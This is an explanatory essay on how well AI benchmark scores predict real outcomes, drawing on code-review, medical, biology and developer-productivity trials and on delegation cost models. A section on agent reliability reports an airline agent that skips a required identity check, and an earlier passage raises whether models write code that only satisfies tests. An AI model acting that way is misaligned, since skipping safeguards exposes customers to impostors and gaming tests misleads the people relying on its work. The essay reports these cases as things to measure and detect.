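Replaying a conversation shows how a model would reply, but not whether the reply helps the user. Evaluators can get closer to real use by asking experts to judge outputs that passed a test, watching people use the system in a trial, or measuring results at work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

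### Expert review of code that passed its tests

In March 2026 METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check fixes to open-source projects. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, would accept the same fixes. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The four reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and said whether they would merge each one into the project. METR didn't tell them whether a change came from a person or an AI.

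Nearly all of these changes had passed the hidden tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, because in a small check the tests had wrongly failed a good change on only one of 27 problems. But METR hadn't picked the changes for that check at random, and OpenAI's audit had found faulty tests in the same benchmark, so this assumption may slightly understate the models' performance.

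Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply an average automated score of about 58%, with acceptance at about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

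The standard error of the 24.2-point gap is 2.7 points, so chance can't explain it. But METR treats the 68% as exact, although it is based on 47 changes. The Wilson interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone means the gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should reject. On that assumption, about 58% of the test-passing changes were good enough to merge. If maintainers wrongly accept one bad change in ten, the figure is about 51%.

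### What the review says about scores and trends

A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues on its own. A forecaster could multiply the score by 0.58 as a first guess, but the right multiplier seems to vary a lot between projects. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, it's unclear whether the models did worse there or the reviewer was stricter.

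The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. Some changes were rejected for code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, and comments might have fixed many of those. Others didn't solve the problem or broke something else. METR says it has not found a limit on what the agents could do with better prompting or feedback.

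Other departures from normal practice affect the comparison in different directions. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models. They also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on. They might have recognised old human-written changes from their own projects, which would raise the 68% and make the adjusted rates for AI too low.

The order of the models may change too. METR used both verdicts to estimate each model's 50% time horizon:

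| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second on the tests and joint last in the maintainers' reviews, which fits METR's remark that its code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The rank correlation between the test-based and maintainer-based time horizons is about 0.46. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five models and METR warns that these horizons are unstable. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the estimates extrapolate beyond the data.

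The study provides much weaker evidence about the trend. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the difference changed sign.

Even a real difference of this kind wouldn't show that progress on tests had become less useful. If maintainers always merge 58% of the changes that pass, a rise in the test score from 40% to 80% raises acceptance from 23% to 46%. The gap between the two doubles from 17 to 34 points, even though a passing change is as likely to be merged as before. METR would have to track the share of passing changes that maintainers accept to find out whether models are increasingly writing code that only satisfies tests.

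Expert review of this kind doesn't require users or a live system. It mainly requires reviewers' time, and suitable reviewers are hard to find. METR recruited its four reviewers by cold email, and they cover three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

### The public and medical chatbots

With a chatbot, the result also depends on what people tell it and what they do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a patient with a persistent headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four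 others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a website they trusted.

When the models got the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

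The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from people leaving out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16 of them. People also did little better than chance when choosing from the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers.

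The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to count as right. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model working alone may have listed more.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. One used 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Models scored above 80% on some of these conditions while people using them scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. But some conditions had very few questions, which weakens this evidence. Tinnitus had six, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points, which is enough noise to hide much of any real relationship.

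In the other test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for people across all the groups. They also behaved far more uniformly than people do. For 26 of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores were weakly related to real people's choices of care and unrelated to the conditions people named. Nubank's simulated customers did better at ranking versions of an agent. But Nubank compared failure rates over whole conversations, and bank customers probably know more about a missing card than patients do about a headache.

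Participants in the trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total for those whose results counted. The doctors' time and the software would add to that, but the trial was still cheap, partly because nobody was really ill. People with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, which could help a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. But it also cites a later evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended that more than half of emergencies be seen within a day or two instead of in the emergency department.

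### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading AI models outscore experts on several tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so governments and AI companies worry that these models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

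The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with model access did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success much less likely or more than doubled its likelihood.

Partial results look more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that model access makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the main outcome.

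Unusually, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted this trial's results. They expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the internet group to finish. The first forecast was clearly too high, since it implies about 21 successes and there were four. The second implies about nine, and the five observed are not few enough to rule it out. The forecasters also expected the models to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval. They overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model, but this trial is not enough to tell whether they overestimated how much the model helped.

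Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks mislead here because experts write the questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice wrong answers. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences for one task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of people with model access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

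Participants in the trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 paid hours in total. They could switch between models, and new ones came out during the trial, so nobody can match the outcome to a particular model's benchmark score. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, especially as models and users improve.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

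METR had found an even larger gap between expectations and results in an earlier trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The measure was the change in average completion time:

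$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Experts in economics forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning forecast 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%.

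The developers defined each task before random assignment, so using AI couldn't improve the result just by leading them to split their work into more tasks. The trial covered only large, mature projects that the developers knew very well, and the AI they used was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. They were paid $150 an hour and spent about two hours on each task, for a total of roughly $74,000.

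This result is now mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

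METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half. The true saving is 30%, but if the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure 23%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

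METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Surveys are no substitute for a trial. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The original trial measured a slowdown in the period covered by the first estimate, though with different people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

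### Outcomes at work

Companies keep records of what their staff produce, so researchers can study many more people at work than in a trial, at little extra cost. But it is hard to work out what would have happened without the AI system. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. They estimate that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more changes than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether to use the tools, and busier ones were more likely to do so, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for such differences. The researchers also note that the number of merged changes doesn't measure the value those changes deliver.

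According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers at MIT and Wharton found that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) offers an explanation from the records of 718 firms, where code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after the firms adopted AI agents. A test of how well a model writes code can't predict this delay, which depends on how many people are free to check the code.

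None of these studies tests whether a higher-scoring model gets more done than a lower-scoring one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) comes closest. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

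With access to Fable 5, the share of proposed changes merged within a week was 1.4 points higher (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, after which the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2).

These merge rates don't fully support the title's claim. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their changes merged within a week, so the rate could rise by only about 7 points. An increase of 1.4 points would reduce the share of changes left unmerged by about a fifth, and an increase of 4.3 points would reduce it by more than half. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% had been merged by the person who proposed them, usually without anyone else's approval, so merging was a much weaker test of quality than review by METR's maintainers.

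The number of changes developers merged per week has no such ceiling. After upgrades, it rose 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). This is better evidence against a large immediate gain, but it covers only the week before and the week after each upgrade. Developers may also have given the new model harder work.

### What a field test of predictive validity needs

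A field test of predictive validity compares scores known in advance with a later outcome that matters to users. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses 96 model configurations to predict scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, from scores on eleven other benchmarks. It keeps the target scores out of the fitting, but the outcomes it predicts are still test scores, so it is not a field test.

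Researchers must record their forecasts, and the rule that turns a score into a forecast, before the results come in. Otherwise they can search for a benchmark that happens to fit. If they compare field results for five systems with 20 benchmarks that are unrelated to those results and to one another, there is a 57% chance that at least one benchmark will have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more with the results.

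The test also needs many systems. With five systems, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99. With 20, the interval is 0.55 to 0.92. With three, as in the medical trial, the usual formula gives no interval. Adding more users makes each system's result more precise but can't make up for having too few systems.

Comparing systems requires the same outcome measure for each, on comparable tasks and users. Published studies rarely match in this way. In a review of research on AI coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures related to productivity, of which a single study typically used five. In the MIT and Wharton figures, the same tools look very different when measured by lines of code rather than by releases.

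Finally, the systems must differ enough for the trial to detect the differences. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and the trial measures each rate with a standard error of 4 points, real differences account for $2^2/(2^2+4^2)$, or 20%, of the variation in the results. Even perfect forecasts would then have an expected correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ with the results. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is about 0.93.

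| Study | Forecasts recorded beforehand | Systems compared | Same outcome measure | Spread between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, code review | No | 5 | Yes | Wide on the tests |
| Bean and colleagues, medical advice | No | 3 | Yes | Small |
| Hong and colleagues, biology | Yes, by experts | None separately | Yes | Unknown |
| Becker and colleagues, developers in 2025 | Yes, by developers and experts | None separately | Yes | Unknown |
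| Hua, merged changes | No | Model pairs | Yes | Almost none in merge rates |

None of the five studies meets all the requirements. The two that recorded forecasts compared results with and without AI, so they tested people's expectations of AI rather than how well a test score predicts performance. Bean and colleagues registered their trial in advance but added the comparisons with exam questions and simulated patients later.

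A proper test seems affordable, at least for medical advice. Researchers could repeat that trial with 20 models and 600 responses for each. At the original rate, paying participants would cost about £15,000. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would publish two forecasts for each model, one based on its exam score and the other on simulated patients. If they included weak old models, the results would vary widely and almost any score would appear to predict them, as with Epoch's correlations between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for half of the variation in the main factor behind the benchmark scores. The researchers should therefore include several models released within the same few months and check whether exam scores predict the results better than release dates do.

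## Using a forecast to decide where to deploy

Suppose a company pays $20 in staff time for each customer claim it handles. If an AI system got a claim wrong and nobody noticed, the company would lose $100. It should give a claim to the system when the expected loss from errors is smaller than the cost of the staff time. If $p$ is the forecast chance of success, $H$ the cost of having a person do the task and $C$ the cost of an undetected error, the condition is

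$$(1-p)\,C < H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{H}{C}$$

With $H = 20$ and $C = 100$, the company should delegate any claim with a forecast above 80%. If an error cost $250, the threshold would be 92%, and the staff should handle a claim with a 90% chance of success.

### What a good forecast saves

In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, a system succeeded on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of the tasks were easy. At the company's costs, its options are:

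| Policy | Cost of an easy task | Cost of a hard task | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate everything | $10 | $70 | $40 |
| Delegate nothing | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Delegate only the easy tasks | $10 | $20 | $15 |

A manager who knows only that the system succeeds on 60% of tasks on average would be right to delegate nothing. Telling the two kinds of task apart is worth $5 per task.

A wrong forecast costs money only if it and the true chance of success $p$ fall on opposite sides of the threshold $t$. The loss on that task is then $C\,|p - t|$. If the forecaster gave the hard tasks an 85% chance, the company would lose $50 on each of them, and its average cost would rise from $15 to $40. If the forecaster gave the easy tasks only 75%, the company would delegate nothing and pay $20. Forecasts of 99% for the easy tasks and 60% for the hard ones would also be badly calibrated, but they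 would lead to the same decisions as the correct forecasts. The success rate on the tasks the company delegates is therefore more informative than a low average calibration error.

The calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI system. If the system cost $5 a task to run, the threshold would rise to 85%. The calculation also assumes that staff make no mistakes. If they got 5% of claims wrong, and each mistake also cost $100, that alone would lower the threshold to 75%.

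A more fragile assumption is that the company can recognise the easy tasks. If it misclassifies one task in five, the AI succeeds on only 78% of the tasks labelled easy, and delegating them raises the average cost to $21, more than using no AI. The saving disappears once the company misclassifies more than one task in six. People's sense of difficulty may not be a good enough guide, because AI systems fail on some tasks that people find easy and succeed on some that people find hard, as Anthis, Cha and colleagues note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

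The cost of an error is also an average. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless, but some are catastrophic. If 99 errors in 100 cost $50 each and the other costs $10,000, the average is about $150 and the threshold is 87%. A company that had seen only the $50 errors would set the threshold at 60%.

Finally, the rule assumes that nobody catches the system's errors. Suppose an employee checks each answer at a cost of $5, notices every mistake and redoes those tasks by hand. An easy task now costs $7 on average and a hard one $19, so using the system for everything costs an average of $13 per task. In practice, people miss some errors, and checking a hard task may take almost as long as doing it.

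### Gans's model of uneven performance

A company that has only a benchmark average can't apply the threshold to each task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans works out how far such an average can mislead when a system is "jagged", meaning that it can do very well on one task and fail on another that looks similar.

The model places tasks along a line, with scattered points where the system has the answer. Between two of these points, the system estimates the answer from the points on either side. For a task at distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, the expected squared error is $d(X-d)/X$. This error is largest in the middle of the gap and averages $X/6$ across it, so longer gaps have larger errors on average.

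Gans compares the line to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span underfoot is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. A walker who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge on the first figure and refuse it on the second. In general,

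$$\text{experienced gap} = \text{average gap} \times (1 + \text{CV}^2)$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1, and users meet twice the error that a benchmark with one test per gap would report.

Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Errors would shrink, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the 4-metre spans. A walker who can see the supports can keep to the short spans. Similarly, the company in the example gains from delegating easy tasks, even though delegating everything would be a mistake.

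The doubling depends on where users' tasks fall. Gans assumes they are spread evenly along the line, but people may mostly ask about common subjects, which training data also cover best. A benchmark full of rare subjects would then make a system look worse than its users find it. The retitled version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), covers both cases by stating that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

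### Reweighting scores by category

An organisation can correct for this if it has a score for each category of task. It multiplies each score $s_d$ by the share $w_d$ of its own work in that category and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_d w_d\, s_d$$

DeepSeek-R1's results on LiveCodeBench, described earlier, show how much the weight given to each difficulty level can matter. R1 solved all the easy problems, 83% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones, for 65.9% overall. If a firm's programming is 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard, R1's reweighted score is 90%. The score falls to 50% if the work is 10% easy, 20% medium and 70% hard.

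At the costs used above, both firms would reject R1 if they saw only the 65.9% figure. The first firm could in fact delegate everything for $10 a task, or about $5 if its staff kept the hard problems. The second would lose money by delegating everything, but delegating only its easy and medium problems would cut its cost from $20 a task to about $17.

This is why Gans asks providers to report performance by category. In the January version of the paper, he also suggests publishing the spread between categories or the worst scores, publishing weighted averages for a few typical uses such as office work and coding, and separately testing for rare but costly errors. Koyejo and colleagues at Stanford (2026) make the related criticism that equal weighting implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable.

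Reweighting corrects the mix of tasks but not a difference in difficulty within a category, as in the earlier example. Gans's argument is also theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how large the error usually is for real organisations.

### How many tasks a forecast can clear

Category scores still treat all the tasks in a category alike, whereas an assessor makes a separate forecast for each. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests how useful such forecasts are for deciding what to delegate. It scores an AI model and its assessor as a pair, because an assessor could perfectly predict the results of a model that always fails, and the pair would still be useless.

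The assessor forecasts the model's chance of success on each item without seeing the model's answer. The evaluator rejects the items with the lowest forecasts until the model's error rate on the rest falls to a tolerated level, such as 5%, 10% or 20%. The score is the share of items that remain. A less accurate model can therefore score higher than a more accurate one if its failures are easier to predict.

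Pacchiardi and colleagues studied 41 models, which are now old. The most accurate, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored about 75%. The researchers paired each model with 12 simple assessors that used only the text of the question, then trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on the rest. Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as guessing or a constant forecast, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7.

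The best pairs of model and assessor did well at a 20% error tolerance, which is not very demanding for a model that is right 75% of the time. The share of accepted items fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor below 5%. It was also lower on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not seen in training. GPT-4o's most surprising failures were on short questions that looked straightforward, while its most surprising successes included long questions about law and engineering.

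Newer models would score higher even with the same assessors. A model with 96% accuracy stays within the 5% error tolerance without rejecting anything, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect a good assessor. The evaluator also chooses the cut-off using the results being scored, while a company has to choose one before it knows the outcomes.

A tolerated error rate is also looser than the delegation threshold, because few errors on easy tasks can offset many on hard ones. Suppose the company has 100 tasks in the half-and-half mix and delegates all 50 easy ones and ten hard ones. The system makes 12 errors in 60 tasks, exactly 20%. Those errors cost $1,200 and staff time on the other 40 tasks costs $800, so the company pays an average of $20 a task and saves nothing. If it delegated only the easy tasks, it would pay $15. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered scoring by cost instead, but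 that would have required separate figures for each application.

### Consistency across repeated runs

A good forecast can save more money with one system than with another of the same accuracy. On the thirty-item test described earlier, one system always solved the same 24 items and the other had an 80% chance on each. Given the company's costs, it would pay an average of $20 a task with the second system whether it delegated or not. With the first, it would pay an average of $4 a task if it could identify the six failures and give those to staff.

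Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as part of a wider study at Princeton University. They use twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How closely repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests |
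| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results |

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are by running each task five times and calculating its success rate, $p$. The task's score is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half of the runs succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The system that always solves the same 24 items scores 1. The other system, which succeeds on each item 80% of the time, would score $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ over many runs. With only five runs per task, it would average 0.49, so their scores somewhat overstate the consistency of inconsistent agents.

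Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the study as covering 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The study's current version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted GAIA's 165 assistant tasks and 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark. The other 24 airline tasks contained errors.

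Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but take them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability (the average of the first three groups) improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA.

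Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but on GAIA they are no better at telling successes from failures, and some of the newest are worse. As with the constant 60% forecast in the earlier example, a company can't use good calibration alone to decide which tasks to delegate. Rabanser and colleagues also asked for confidence after the agent had finished, so a company can use these figures to help decide whether to accept a result, but not whether to start the task.

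The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Inconsistency also matters less for some tasks than the consistency score suggests. If a system has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right 94% of the time. A company can take a majority vote on a question with a short answer, but not with an agent that pays out a refund on every run.

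How much reliability a company needs also depends on whether someone reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The delegation rule supports this when errors are expensive, but at $100 an error, a 90% success rate is good enough without review.

### When to make a new forecast

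A forecast describes a particular system doing particular work, and both change after deployment. Some changes require new tests, while others only require new arithmetic:

| Change | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | A storm brings in more complicated claims | Reweight the existing forecasts |
| Users or kinds of task | The company opens the service to customers abroad | Test a sample of the new requests |
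| Model version | The developer replaces the model | Rerun the test items and refit the assessor |
| Tools, data or harness | The agent gains a search tool | Rerun the items that the change could affect |
| Costs | Staff time becomes more expensive | Move the threshold and keep the forecast |

New users can affect a model's accuracy even if they want the same things as the old ones, because they may word their requests differently. In the Princeton study, rewording requests without changing their meaning lowered many models' accuracy. Failing tools and changed data formats had little effect on most models, but the researchers tested only some of the changes an agent may encounter. They recommend rerunning tests regularly, because databases, tools and documents can change without anyone thinking of it as a new deployment.

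The tests are still needed after a model update, even if the benchmark score improves. Princeton University researchers warn in their comment to NIST that a more accurate model may be no more consistent, robust or well calibrated than its predecessor. If the new model fails on different tasks, an assessor built for the old model will send it the wrong tasks.

The company also needs to look for changes that nobody announced. Undetected errors don't show up in its records, so someone has to check a random sample of the delegated tasks. If the forecast success rate is 90% and the forecast is right, a sample of 20 tasks would still contain four or more errors 13% of the time, so four errors are weak evidence of a problem. A sample of 100 would contain 20 or more errors only about once in 500 times.

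Checkers should read what the agent did as well as its final answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The customer was genuine, so the outcome was fine, but an impostor could have changed the booking in the same way.

The company also needs to check the tasks that it still leaves to staff. It can run the AI system on a sample of them without using the answers, then compare the answers with the staff's work. This costs little beyond running the system, and without it the company wouldn't notice when an update had made some of those tasks worth delegating to the system.
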